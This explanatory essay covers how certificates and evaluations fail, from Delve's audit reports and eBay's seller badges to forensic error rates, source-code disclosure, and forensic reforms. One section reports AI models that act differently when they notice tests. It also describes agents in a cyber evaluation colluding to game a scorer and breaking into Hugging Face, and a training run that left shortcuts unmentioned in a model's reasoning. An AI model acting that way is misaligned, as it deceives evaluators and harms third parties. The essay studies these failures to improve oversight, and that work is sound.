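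Part of the case against Delve comes from a leaked spreadsheet of client reports. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) says that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports contained nearly identical text, including the same grammatical errors. The 259 "Type II" reports among them, which cover a period of months, all had identical auditor's conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word.

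Delve disputes the claims and attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates could explain part of the evidence, since auditors do use standard wording and a template can carry a typing error into hundreds of reports. They would not explain the more important allegations, that minutes were fabricated and that conclusions were written before the period under review had ended. Counting repeated phrases cannot settle those allegations. Someone would have to compare the reports with what the client companies actually did.

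Workplace Privacy Report, a law-firm blog, described the dispute as still unfolding. Lawyers have also been investigating a data breach at another start-up, Mercor. Captain Compliance's *Sued, Breached, and Betrayed* blames the breach partly on Mercor's trust in Delve, but the article carries an advertisement for one of Delve's rivals. A case about the breach might not test the allegations against Delve.

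If the allegations are true, some of the certified companies were victims as well. A start-up could have paid for help with an audit, received a clean report and shown it to customers in good faith. Questioning the start-up's staff would then reveal no intent to deceive.

### When the system responds to the test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised the emissions test. An AI model may learn to behave differently in tests without anybody intending it, because training rewards whatever behaviour scores well. In that case, there may be no engineer to blame and no line of code that reveals the cheating.

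Models notice some tests. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from one automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic said this did not undermine its judgement that the model was safe, but called it an urgent sign that tests needed to be more realistic. Noticing a test does no harm if the model behaves as it would have anyway. The 13% counts only transcripts in which the model remarked on the test, so it may have noticed more often than it said.

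A model can also respond to who seems to be running the test. A Transluce study from August 2026 found that models were more cautious with apparent employees of AI companies. The study covered 280 identities, four tasks and 24 models, according to *Models Notice Who Is Asking* (highlearningrate, 2026). The changes in behaviour were small, and often appeared even when the model gave no sign of recognising the person. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Transluce says that tests with invented users may systematically miss behaviour that depends on a real person's identity. It found nothing obviously harmful in the narrow set of situations it tried, but warns that such behaviour could be an early form of something worse, such as deliberately doing badly in evaluations.

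Agents can also target the scoring instead of the task. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with each other and worked together for days to get the scorer to accept results they had not earned. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR interpreted the attack as an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

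A motive is hard to establish from an agent's messages, and the investigators had only six days on site. They also found that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed. This should worry auditors, who often have little evidence besides such records. The episode took place during an evaluation of hacking skills, which is an unusual setting, so it is weak evidence of how often an invoice agent would do anything similar. But it does show that a system under test may interfere with the scoring.

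Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. There was no attack, and apparently nobody planned this result. An auditor who looked for shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement, even though much of the change was in how often the model mentioned them.

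Google gave this as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning, so at least one developer is trying to keep the evidence usable. A competitor under pressure to pass an audit might be tempted to use such a penalty, or might apply one by mistake and never notice.

None of these findings measures how much test-dependent behaviour lowers the chance of catching a dangerous system. The effect could be slight for ordinary products, but it is likely to be largest for the most capable models, which frontier audits are meant to cover.

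### What gaming does to a certificate's value

In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 AI systems were dangerous, and a check that caught 80% of the dangerous ones cut the risk among certified systems from 10% to 2.3%. If gaming reduced the share caught to 30%, 70 dangerous systems would pass along with the same 855 safe ones, and 7.6% of certified systems (70 of 925) would be dangerous. The check would catch only 30% if the makers of five in every eight dangerous systems found a way round it and it still caught 80% of the rest.

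The certificate is still somewhat informative, because 7.6% is lower than the 10% risk that buyers would face with no check. But a buyer who relies on the old figure now underestimates the risk by a factor of more than three. The buyer would not be able to tell this from the certificate's documents, since the standard, the auditor and the number of tests could all be the same as before.

The calculation assumes that every developer applies. TRUSTe's experience is a reason to try assuming instead that all the makers of dangerous systems apply but only half the makers of safe ones do, perhaps because the rest already have a good reputation.

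| Share of dangerous systems caught | Everyone applies: certified systems that are dangerous | Half the safe ones stay away: certified systems that are dangerous | Half the safe ones stay away: uncertified systems that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 14.5% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 14.1% | 6.0% |
| 5% | 10% | 18.2% | 1.0% |

In the middle row, a certified system is more than twice as likely to be dangerous as an uncertified one, which is the pattern Edelman found. The check still works a little, because a dangerous system that applies is more likely to fail than a safe one. But the check is weak, and dangerous systems are more likely to apply than safe ones. When half the safe systems don't apply, the check must catch more than 52.5% of the dangerous ones for a certified system to be less likely to be dangerous than an uncertified one.

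The 30% and the one-half are invented, and nobody has measured the real figures for AI. But they show why an issuer should find out who is not applying, as well as how good its tests are.

### When chasing a badge improves conduct

Sellers who work to win a badge may serve their customers better as a result. *Designing Quality Certificates* (Hui, Jin and Liu, 2022) studied about 381,000 eBay sellers before and after the site changed the rules for its Top Rated badge in February 2016. The old rules had relied heavily on buyers' ratings, so a seller could lose the badge because a courier was late. The new rules counted things sellers could control. At most 0.5% of a seller's transactions could end in a cancellation by the seller or an unresolved complaint, and at most 5% of parcels could go out late according to the tracking data.

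eBay sellers improved on the measures that counted under its new rules. Sellers just missing the limit for late parcels, with 5% to 6% late, improved more than those just meeting it, with 4% to 5% late. The difference was about 0.5 percentage points after eBay announced the rules and nearly 0.8 once they took effect.

A fixed limit also gave sellers who were well inside it a reason to relax, and they drifted towards it. We would expect some drift by chance, since an unusually good record tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, but the comparison of sellers on either side of the limit suggests that the limit itself mattered.

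Sellers did not appear to neglect what eBay had stopped counting. Hui and colleagues found no systematic change in how many items failed to arrive or did not match their description, or in the share of positive feedback. The badge's effect on prices rose slightly, from 1.5% to 1.8%, so buyers did not value it less. These results cover only six months under the new rules, and eBay changed the rules for everybody at once, which left no comparison group. The researchers nevertheless had records from inside the marketplace, and nobody has published comparable data about an AI certificate.

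In the published version of the study, Hui, Jin and Liu (2025) report that buyers valued the new badge more, and were more likely to buy on eBay again, in markets where eBay's own data agreed more closely with what buyers reported. Putting the missing details on another page would have helped little, because fewer than 1% of buyers ever opened a seller's profile. In *When a Trust Badge Changes What Sellers Do*, Sifat and Alam (2026) interviewed the researchers, who advised platforms to assume that sellers will aim for the limits and to keep monitoring what the badge leaves out.

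eBay's measures were hard to game because a carrier scanned the parcels, and because the easiest way to get fewer late scans is to post things on time. A policy document or a fixed set of 400 emails has neither advantage. For the invoice agent, the closest equivalent would be a count of payments to thieves, taken from customers' bank records. The company could bring that number down by making the agent safer, though it would have trouble doing so by memorising a test. Like customers' pooled records, the count would miss harm that nobody has noticed.

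## Disputes over disclosing error rates and methods

eBay could tell whether its sellers had improved because it held their records. Someone buying a certified AI agent has no such records, and can spot a weak or gamed check only if somebody discloses how the check works and how often it is wrong. American prosecutors and forensic examiners resisted both kinds of disclosure for years, and some of their arguments were good.

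### The demand for an error rate

PCAST held that an examiner who reports a match should also report how often examiners in proper studies matched samples from different sources, and how often they recognised samples from the same source. The examiner should also show that the studies used samples like those in the case. Jurors in fingerprint cases would hear that the rate of false identifications could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another.

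The Justice Department took the opposite approach in draft guidelines of June 2016. Its examiners could name a shoe as the source of a print, but they could not claim to have ruled out every other shoe or give any error rate for the method or the examiner. PCAST welcomed the attempt to stop sweeping claims but saw no logical difference between naming one shoe and ruling out all others, since anyone who believes that one shoe made a print must believe that no other shoe did. In PCAST's view, the new wording could only be a way to admit that the examiner might be wrong, and jurors would then need to know how likely that was. PCAST quoted a judge who thought a match without an error rate was worth no more than "the vision of a psychic".

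That September, Attorney General Loretta Lynch said the department would not adopt PCAST's recommendations on admitting forensic evidence, according to The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016). The department published a longer reply in January 2021. In its press release, *Justice Department Publishes Statement on 2016 President's Council of Advisors*, the department acknowledged that several courts had by then relied on PCAST to limit what firearms examiners could say.

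### Whether a study average fits the case

The Department of Justice correctly objected that "no single error rate is applicable to all labs, examiners, or cases". In the first Ames firearms study, the five weakest of the 218 examiners were wrong in 40% of their different-source comparisons, while the other 213 were wrong in about 0.1% of theirs. *PCAST and the Ames Bullet Cartridge Study* (2016) quotes the study's warning that its 1% average did not mean each examiner would make a false identification 1% of the time.

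But jurors rarely know which kind of examiner is testifying. For an examiner drawn at random from the 218, the chance of a false identification in a different-source comparison is (5/218 × 40%) + (213/218 × 0.1%), or about 1%. That average is the right figure for a juror who knows nothing else about the examiner, and a better one would have to come from the examiner's own results. Someone with a 40% error rate has only a 0.6% chance of getting through ten such comparisons without a false identification, so even a short, realistic test could show which kind an examiner is. The objection is therefore a good reason to give jurors the examiner's test record along with the average, rather than to withhold both.

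Prosecutors also objected that the studies leave out the second examiner who checks each match in real casework. Kaminar, writing in a journal for Texas prosecutors, inferred that the true error rate is lower than PCAST calculated. It probably is lower, but the size of the difference depends on how often both examiners make errors on the same samples. A laboratory could measure this by giving second examiners known samples without the first examiner's answer.

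The Justice Department did not stick to its objection that a rate from a few studies cannot be generalised. It went on to say that false-identification rates in firearms studies were "around 1% or less in most cases", and called this a good measure of the error rate that judges consider under *Daubert*. If this figure is good enough to help get the evidence into court, it is hard to see why jurors should not hear the figure too. Temple Law School's *“Trumpian” Forensics* (2021) accuses the department of disparaging all error-rate studies while quoting reports about them selectively.

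Finally, the department argued that the risk of error in the particular case matters more than any rate, and that the defence can usually have the evidence retested. Outside examiners did catch mistakes when they retested the District of Columbia's cartridge cases, but in the Mayfield case the expert chosen by the defence repeated the FBI's mistake. Error rates would also help a defence lawyer with little money decide which evidence to retest.

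### Whether PCAST's criteria and figures were fair

PCAST treated forensic comparison as part of metrology, the science of measurement. The Justice Department replied that examiners compare features by eye and give their conclusions in words, so they don't measure anything. The Innocence Project (2021) answered that the department had misunderstood PCAST. Researchers can count how often examiners' conclusions are wrong even if the examiners took no measurements.

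The complaint that PCAST's criteria were too narrow has more merit. Melson (2018), in *The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) Report*, argued that PCAST had disregarded a large number of studies in which examiners matched samples accurately. Flawed studies contain some information, and a rule that treats them all as worthless discards it. But PCAST was less rigid than this suggests. In its 2017 addendum, it let judges decide whether one well-designed firearms study, together with some imperfect ones, was legally sufficient. It insisted that examiners report the error rate whatever the judges decided.

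The critics were most convincing about the figures. Melson objected that PCAST presented upper bounds as if they were error rates. For example, PCAST's figure of 1 in 306 for fingerprints was an upper bound, and the observed rate was about half that.

Amie Ely, who ran an ethics centre for state attorneys general, pointed out that the 1 in 18 figure came from an unpublished study. Ely added that its researchers blamed most of the wrong matches on clerical errors, which a second examiner had "caught". Second examiners had in fact checked only about a third of the wrong matches, but a juror who heard "1 in 18" would still have got a badly wrong idea of how often examiners accuse the wrong person.

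The remedy for a misleading error rate is to give jurors better numbers. They could hear both the observed rate and the bound, with an explanation of each. They also need PCAST's second number, the share of same-source samples that examiners identify. In the first Ames study, examiners who reached a conclusion identified 99.6% of the same-source samples and 1.5% (1 in 66) of the different-source ones. An identification was therefore about 65 times as likely when the gun had fired the cartridge as when it had not. A juror who hears only "1 in 66" could easily mistake it for the chance that the defendant is innocent, which also depends on all the other evidence.

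### When nobody has measured the rate

PCAST recommended that prosecutors not use forensic evidence when there is no adequate study of the method, or at least tell the court clearly that the studies are missing. A committee that covers hair comparison readily acknowledged to PCAST that the method's error rate was unknown, but denied that this made the discipline "any less scientific". PCAST answered that the missing error rate was the central issue.

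*Up to the Courts* points out that judges can also admit a method with limits. For instance, a judge could let an examiner describe the similarities between two shoeprints but not declare a match.

Saying nothing about accuracy is risky because surveys suggest that people assume someone has measured it. When the error rate is unknown, the examiner should therefore say so and add any partial evidence. PCAST wanted jurors in hair cases to hear that DNA testing had contradicted 11% of the matches in the FBI's 2002 check, even though that figure was not a false-identification rate.

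The issuer of an AI certificate could follow the same rule. Suppose an evaluator plants flaws in five AI agents that process invoices, and its tests catch all five. The observed miss rate is zero, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the true rate is 45%, and the issuer should publish both figures. If nobody has run such a test, the issuer should state on the certificate that nobody knows how often the check passes a dangerous agent.

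### TrueAllele and the secrecy of methods

An average error rate cannot show whether a method went wrong in a particular case. The defence may need to see how the method works to find that out, but with forensic software the method can be a trade secret.

TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, interprets DNA samples that are too small or too mixed for ordinary analysis. It calculates how much more likely the data would be if the defendant contributed to the sample than if a stranger did. In April 2017 two men fired into a group of people in Jersey City, killing one and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Ordinary analysis couldn't interpret the DNA from the guns, but TrueAllele linked one of the defendants, Corey Pickett, to a revolver. Pickett's lawyers asked for the program's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, and the trial judge denied the request.

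Mark Perlin, a co-founder of Cybergenetics, argues for keeping the source code of its program TrueAllele secret in *Declaration of Mark W. Perlin*, written for a case in Washington State. The program has about 170,000 lines of dense mathematical code, and Perlin says that a few dozen lines can take hours to decipher. At two hours for every 40 lines, one person would need more than four years to read it all. He argues that the program should be judged by testing it on known samples, and that none of its more than thirty validation studies used the source code. He also argues that disclosure could ruin the company, because it had spent millions of dollars on the program, at least five other groups had developed similar software, and no court can make a competitor forget a secret. Perlin offered to answer opposing experts' questions, or to license the program for a base fee of $60,000.

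Testing is the better guide to accuracy, but Perlin's position on it was inconsistent. He told PCAST that his software did not need empirical testing because it was mathematically impossible for its method to implicate the wrong person. PCAST replied that the calculation depends on assumptions about DNA that may be false. The developer of a rival program, STRmix, agreed that testing was necessary. In a New York murder case, the two programs had given conflicting results on whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA.

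The studies were not very independent either. In *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software*, Abebe, Hardt and colleagues (2022) found that Perlin had co-written seven of the eight TrueAllele validation studies on one list. They add that even an independent study may not fit the case. A program that is right about 99% of mixtures can still be wrong about a particular defendant's sample.

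The defence's best argument was that other programs had contained errors. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division ruled that Pickett could have the code under a protective order, which limits who may see it and what they may do with it. The judges cited outside reviews that had found serious errors in the code of a breathalyser and of FST, New York City's own DNA program. According to *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026), FST left out some of the less informative DNA data, and this omission exaggerated the evidence of guilt. Nobody could have learned of it from descriptions of the method. The judges also cited coding errors in STRmix, though STRmix (2021) disputes some of what was said about its software in the briefs.

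Most courts have sided with the developer. Cen and colleagues counted more than fifty criminal proceedings with hearings on whether to admit TrueAllele. The defence sought the source code in 24 of them and got it in three. The legal test made little visible difference. State courts that applied *Frye* refused access in 12 of 13 cases, and courts that applied *Daubert* refused in three of four. All three successful requests were fairly recent, and in each case the defence could point to errors that reviewers had found in similar software.

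Many court refusals to order disclosure of source code were less independent than they appear. Criminal Legal News' *New Jersey Appellate Court Holds Defendant Entitled to Source Code* reports that later courts relied on a Pennsylvania ruling without examining its reasoning, which the New Jersey judges called a "house of cards".

A protective order with heavy penalties for breaking it seems a reasonable answer to the fear of competitors. Perlin disagreed, and *Innovating Criminal Justice* (2018) reports that he refused access in a California case even after the defence offered to sign a protective order. His company, Cybergenetics, has since relented somewhat. On its page *TrueAllele® Source Code Access*, it tells legal teams that they may run the program on case data and request the code under a confidentiality agreement.

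Abebe and colleagues think the defence needs to run the software on samples it chooses, because people can learn little from code alone about how often a program is wrong. Such testing matters even more for AI, since a determined expert can eventually read 170,000 lines of code, but nobody can read a large model's weights in the same way. Cen and colleagues suggest that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, an outsider who can query the model freely and has enough computing power and the records of past use may not need the weights.

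### What AI companies and evaluators leave out

Derek Mobley is suing the software company Workday, alleging that its applicant-screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability. When his lawyers asked for the data Workday had used to evaluate one tool for bias, the company answered that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model" and that no such data existed. His lawyers pointed to a Workday fact sheet that described statistical tests for bias. Cen and colleagues report that the court accepted the company's answer without further inquiry. They warn that such rulings reward companies for not testing, because companies that don't test have no results that could be used as evidence.

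Published evaluations have gaps too. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 reports that developers and outside evaluators published on advanced AI models between 2023 and early 2025. They gave each report 0 for a topic it omitted, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one.

| Topic | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
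| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Reasons for their choices | 1.10 |
| Review by others, and clear communication | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access to the model, time and other resources | 0.35 |
| How the evaluators were chosen and paid | 0.15 |

No report fully covered either of the last two topics, and only three included any information on how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Some of the reports were developers' accounts of their own tests, so readers can guess who paid. But access matters in every evaluation. A finding of no dangerous behaviour is much weaker evidence if the evaluators spent two days typing questions than if they spent two months testing with the safety filters off. The scores measure only disclosure, so a thorough evaluation could score worse than a poor one.

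More disclosure is not always better. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that verifiability can undermine accountability. This could happen with the invoice agent. The company could let anyone verify that its certificate is genuine, that the auditor is accredited and that the agent in use is the version the auditor tested. A customer who lost money could confirm all three and still not learn who decided that 400 weak emails were enough.

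### Rates and conditions in place of a bare pass

Agents with very different failure rates can earn the same badge under a pass mark, so buyers could compare products better if evaluators published the rates. Suppose an evaluator runs three invoice agents many times through the same 25 scenarios, and they fail in 1%, 4% and 50% of runs.

The rates would still describe only those 25 scenarios. Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent tests, so the difference between 1% and 4% would be less certain than the difference between either rate and 50%. A buyer would also need to know how often such tests miss an agent that fails in ordinary use.

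Test conditions matter as much as rates. An evaluator might report that a model broke into a simulated company network in every completed run. That result is less alarming if nobody was defending the network, or if a mistake in the evaluator's setup gave the model extra access at the start. Readers can allow for such a mistake only if the evaluator discloses it. They also need to know how many runs did not finish, because leaving those runs out can distort the result as easily as missing answers distort a study of firearms examiners.

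PCAST also wanted forensic laboratories to disclose their own mistakes, and it recommended that the FBI regularly publish the quality problems in its casework, as the Netherlands Forensic Institute does. A private auditor has less reason to disclose its mistakes, because a developer might prefer to hire a firm that has never admitted one.

### Publishing results without spoiling the test

If the evaluator published the 400 emails, the invoice company could train its agent to resist exactly those, and thieves could copy the ones that worked. Even a list of what the evaluator did not test carries some risk, since it might prompt thieves to try, say, emails in Portuguese. But thieves can find that gap themselves, and a buyer who knows about it can have a person check those invoices.

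Disclosing scores can weaken a test even when the emails stay secret. Suppose the company submits 20 versions of its agent, each of which has a true failure rate of 2% but fails on different emails. On average, a version will fail on 8 of the 400 emails, but there is a 57% chance that at least one will fail on three or fewer by luck. The company can then advertise a failure rate below 1% without having improved the agent. An evaluator can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts, publishing how many there were, and testing the chosen version again on new emails.

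Most of what a buyer needs gives little away:

| Information | Who could see it |
|---|---|
| Numbers of tests, failures, inconclusive results and attempts | Everyone |
| The version, settings, languages and general types of attack | Everyone |
| The evaluator's access, time and pay, and any known mistakes | Everyone |
| Old test emails | Everyone, once new ones have replaced them and the attacks no longer work |
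| Current test emails and attacks that still work | Regulators and a second auditor, under a confidentiality agreement |

The fourth row follows PCAST, which wanted the problems in examiners' proficiency tests released afterward so that other scientists could judge whether they were hard enough. The arrangement in the last row resembles the protective order in the Pickett case. It would let a second auditor discover that all 400 emails were variations on 20 tricks, which no published failure rate would show.

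## What the forensic reforms changed

PCAST could recommend that laboratories disclose their errors, but it could not require them to. In 2009 the National Academy of Sciences had proposed a stronger body, a national forensic institute independent of police and prosecutors, but Congress never created it. The smaller measures adopted instead have had the most effect on what federal examiners may say in court. They have had less effect on how often laboratories test their examiners, and the least on which methods judges admit.

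### The National Commission on Forensic Science

In 2013 the Justice Department and NIST set up the National Commission on Forensic Science, whose 33 members included scientists, judges, lawyers and laboratory directors. It could only advise, and each recommendation needed a two-thirds vote. It still made more than 40 recommendations, and the department adopted most of them.

The department's strongest resistance was to sharing its own files. In early 2015 it tried to stop the commission from voting on whether federal laboratories should disclose more records to defence lawyers than the procedural rules required. Jed Rakoff, the only federal judge on the commission, resigned in protest. He returned after Sally Yates, the new deputy attorney general, withdrew the objection, according to *The Justice Department’s Explanation for the End of the National Commission* (2017). The recommendation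 passed, and in January 2017 the department gave prosecutors new guidance on disclosing forensic evidence.

The department also told its prosecutors to use accredited laboratories where practicable. At the commission's last meeting, a department official said that no recommendation had mattered more in practice than this one, but he was repeating what others had told him and gave no figures. Federal censuses show that the share of publicly funded crime laboratories with accreditation rose from 70% in 2002 to 88% in 2014, before the department announced its policy.

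The reforms also produced a code of professional conduct for federal laboratories, which *Reflecting Back*, by the National Commission on Forensic Science, lists among the commission's achievements. But the Justice Department could adopt a recommendation without carrying it out. In August 2014 the commission asked for a national survey of who does forensic work and what they can do. The department agreed within two weeks, but nobody had completed the survey when the commission wrote its closing summary.

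In April 2017 Attorney General Jeff Sessions let the commission expire and replaced it with an in-house adviser and an internal committee (Gurman 2017, *Sessions says Justice Department will end forensic science commission*). The department's official told members only that a new administration had to realign resources with its priorities, chiefly violent crime. The American Statistical Association's *Department of Justice Announces It Will Not Renew National Commission* (2017) reports that the district attorneys' national association applauded the decision, while six of the commission's scientists had urged Sessions to renew it. Gurman adds that the department was reconsidering a plan to check whether FBI experts in other fields had overstated their findings as the hair examiners had.

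The commission had been about to take up harder questions, including how to measure error rates, but it might not have made much progress on them. At its final meeting, members rejected two subcommittees' proposals for stricter standards on reports and testimony, according to *Up to the Courts*.

### Standards that laboratories may adopt

NIST still runs the other body that came out of that period, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees (OSAC). Its committees of practitioners and researchers review technical standards and list the approved ones on a public registry. Laboratories can choose whether to follow the standards. According to NIST's *OSAC Standards Bulletin* (2026), the registry held 262 standards that September, and more than 290 forensic organisations were taking part in a survey of who uses them.

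Most of this is useful and routine, but it does not test whether methods work. Of the 14 standards added to the registry that month, five cover training, and others cover topics such as preventing DNA contamination and testing smokeless powder.

A reorganisation in October 2025 closed OSAC's statistics task group and its subcommittee on forensic dentistry. The new structure, described in NIST's *OSAC Redefines Structure, Authorities, and Processes for Greater Impact*, could still give statisticians more power. They now have votes on every area committee and on the nine-member panel that gives final approval to OSAC's own proposed standards, whereas the statistics group had only been a resource for the governing board. It is not yet clear whether weak standards are now rejected more often.

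### Regulators in Texas and in England and Wales

Texas gave its reformers more power after a bad start. The legislature created the Texas Forensic Science Commission in 2005 to investigate complaints of negligence and misconduct in laboratories. One of its first cases concerned Cameron Todd Willingham, whom Texas had executed in 2004 for killing his three daughters by arson. A fire scientist hired by the commission found that the arson testimony had no scientific basis. In 2009, two days before the scientist was due to appear at a hearing, Governor Rick Perry replaced three of the commission's members, including the chairman, and the new chairman cancelled the hearing. In 2011 the state's attorney general decided that the commission could not investigate evidence from before its creation.

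The legislature later widened the Texas commission's powers, and the commission now accredits laboratories and licenses their analysts. In 2016 it recommended that Texas courts stop admitting bite-mark comparison until researchers had validated it. The recommendation did not bind judges, but no federal agency had gone so far. The commission has also encouraged accredited laboratories to adopt OSAC's standards voluntarily, and NIST reports that Houston's laboratory adopted some of the committees' guidelines.

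England and Wales have had a Forensic Science Regulator since 2008, but for most of that time the regulator could not enforce its standards. Many police forces missed the regulator's deadlines for getting their digital and fingerprint units accredited. Successive governments promised legal powers, but Parliament granted them only in 2021, when it passed a backbencher's bill. The resulting code of practice came into force in October 2023. The regulator can now investigate a laboratory or police unit and order it to stop an activity that puts justice at risk. A breach of the code does not automatically exclude the evidence, but a court may take the breach into account.

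The regulators' powers are a real change, because a laboratory that ignores the regulator in England, or loses its accreditation in Texas, may have to stop work. Neither regulator appears to have measured whether examiners make fewer mistakes as a result.

### What examiners now say

In February 2018 the Justice Department finalized its first "uniform language" for testimony and reports, which covered fingerprints. It later issued versions for firearms, hair, shoeprints and other fields. The rules forbid federal examiners to claim a zero error rate, to say they have ruled out every other source, or to cite the number of cases they have done as a measure of their accuracy. The rules also keep the department's 2016 restriction on the phrase "reasonable scientific certainty". Together they ban most of what the hair review had counted as errors.

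As in the 2016 draft, an examiner may declare a match without giving an error rate. The uniform language binds only the department's staff, while state courts handle at least 90% of American prosecutions. A psychiatrist who used "reasonable degree of scientific certainty" in a report for Rakoff's court a few years ago said he had no idea what the phrase meant. Lawyers in earlier state cases had told him he had to include it.

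Fingerprint examiners have been slow to go further. *Mt. Everest—we are going to lose many* (2021), a survey by Swofford, Cole and King, found that almost none of the examiners surveyed reported how probable their conclusions were, rather than just declaring a match. Two-thirds thought it inappropriate to report probabilities, most often because they feared that defence lawyers would exploit the uncertainty or that others would misunderstand it.

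The improvement since the hair review is a change in policy. The Justice Department does not seem to have published how often its examiners follow the new language, so nobody outside the department can check the effect on testimony. The effect on verdicts may also be small, because the wording of a match mattered little in the mock-jury experiments.

### Blind tests in Houston

The Houston Forensic Science Center took over the city's forensic work from the police department in 2014 and began *blind testing* the next year. Staff make up a case, for example by firing a gun or leaving prints on a bottle, and submit it as if it came from a detective, so the examiner treats it as real work.

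*Up to the Courts* explains why few laboratories give examiners blind tests. Police paperwork usually reveals details of the crime, and examiners often talk to investigators before finishing their work, so a made-up case is easy to spot. In Houston, case managers stand between examiners and investigators. In *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (2020), Hundl, Neuman and colleagues reported that the Houston centre had submitted 973 blind samples over about three years. Examiners had completed 901 of them and recognised only 51 as tests.

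Later papers gave results for two comparison methods:

| Section | Blind cases | False identifications | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints (Gardner, Neuman and Kelley, 2021) | 144, with 376 prints | None | Other kinds of error were more common |
| Firearms (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) | 51, with 570 conclusions | None | No false eliminations; about 40% of conclusions were inconclusive |

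Houston's tests are some of the best evidence in favour of forensic examiners, because the examiners did not know they were being tested. The sample is still small. If all 570 firearms conclusions had been independent comparisons of samples from different guns, the 95% upper bound on the rate of false identifications would be about 0.5%. Many of the samples came from the same gun and several came from each case, so the real bound is higher. Houston's laboratory also chose to test itself, which a worse laboratory might not do.

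One suspicion about black-box studies is that examiners answer "inconclusive" more readily in them than in casework. Houston's examiners often gave that answer in made-up cases they thought were real, which weakens the suspicion. It could still be right, because the made-up cases may have been unusually hard.

A federal census found that only 10% of publicly funded crime laboratories used blind tests in 2014. Small laboratories have the most trouble running these tests, since they may have nobody to prepare the test cases or hide them from examiners.

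### New studies after the criticism

Defenders of forensic science can also point to many new black-box studies, including the second Ames study of firearms and tests of palm print, shoeprint and handwriting examiners. In a 2022 study, 86 handwriting examiners wrongly attributed writing to the same person in 3.1% of comparisons between different people's writing. The rate was 8.7% when the two writers were twins.

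Noblis and the FBI, who ran the 2011 fingerprint study, published another in 2025. Its 156 examiners compared prints that came up in searches of the FBI's current database, the kind of search that had led the FBI to Brandon Mayfield. They made false identifications in 0.2% of different-source comparisons and false eliminations in 4.2% of same-source ones. The 2011 rates were 0.15% and 7.5%, but the two studies used different prints, so comparing the rates does not show whether examiners have improved.

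The studies mostly measure how accurate examiners are, which was the main evidence missing in 2009. Many have the same weaknesses as earlier studies, such as relying on volunteers and having comparisons that examiners left unanswered. They are still a considerable achievement for fields whose members used to testify that their methods could not be wrong.

### Why judges kept admitting weak methods

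The Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert* gave American judges the authority to demand such studies. Most did not, partly because of earlier rulings. An Illinois court had accepted fingerprints in 1911, and by 1993 a judge could cite decades of decisions in their favour. Appeals courts usually overturn a ruling on expert evidence only if the trial judge abused their discretion, so a judge who followed precedent was unlikely to be overturned. Excluding a familiar method risked an appeal from the prosecution and perhaps the collapse of the case.

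A verdict does not show whether the forensic examiner was right. A federal judge in Indiana overlooked this in 2000 when he reasoned that a century of criminal trials had tested fingerprint methods. *Up to the Courts* recounts that a firearms examiner made the same mistake in 2008, when Rakoff asked him how his error rate could be zero. He answered that "in every case I've testified, the guy's been convicted". Those convictions were weak evidence that his testimony was correct, because the testimony had helped to produce them.

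In January 2002 Louis Pollak, a federal judge in Philadelphia, briefly broke with precedent by ruling that FBI examiners could describe fingerprints but not declare a match. The government asked him to reconsider, and in March he reversed himself. He thought courts should not give up good evidence while waiting for better research. Two years later the FBI wrongly matched Mayfield to the Madrid print.

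Judges also trusted cross-examination to expose a weak expert, and *Daubert* recommends it for "shaky but admissible" evidence. It can work when the lawyer has something to use, as when mock jurors heard about an examiner's bad test record. If nobody has measured the error rate, the lawyer may have nothing to ask about. *Up to the Courts* also points out that a comparison depends on the examiner's mental judgement, which no lawyer can inspect, and that jurors have little experience of their own to compare it with.

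Good questions take preparation, and many defence lawyers must ask a judge for money to hire an expert to help. The judge may be a former prosecutor who used to present the same kind of evidence, and in many states judges must also win elections.

### Firearms rulings after PCAST

Judges have changed their approach most in firearms comparison. *Judging Firearms Evidence* (2024), by Garrett, Tucker and Scurich, traces more than a century of rulings. *Daubert* made little difference at first. Judges became noticeably more sceptical only after the scientific reports, and they then usually restricted what the examiner could say. In 2019, for example, a judge in the District of Columbia allowed an examiner to testify only that a gun could not be excluded.

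The most prominent decision of this kind is *Abruquah v. State* (2023), from Maryland's highest court. Prosecutors had accused Kobina Abruquah of shooting his housemate, and an examiner testified without qualification that bullets from the scene came from his revolver. The court ruled four to three that the jury should not have heard that conclusion, and it ordered a new trial. It held that the studies supported testimony that the marks were consistent with those from a known gun, but no stronger conclusion. The majority was troubled by the studies' many inconclusive answers and doubted whether the results carried over to casework. The dissenters thought the trial judge was entitled to admit the testimony. Jurors may still hear "consistent with" as a match, which would limit the ruling's effect.

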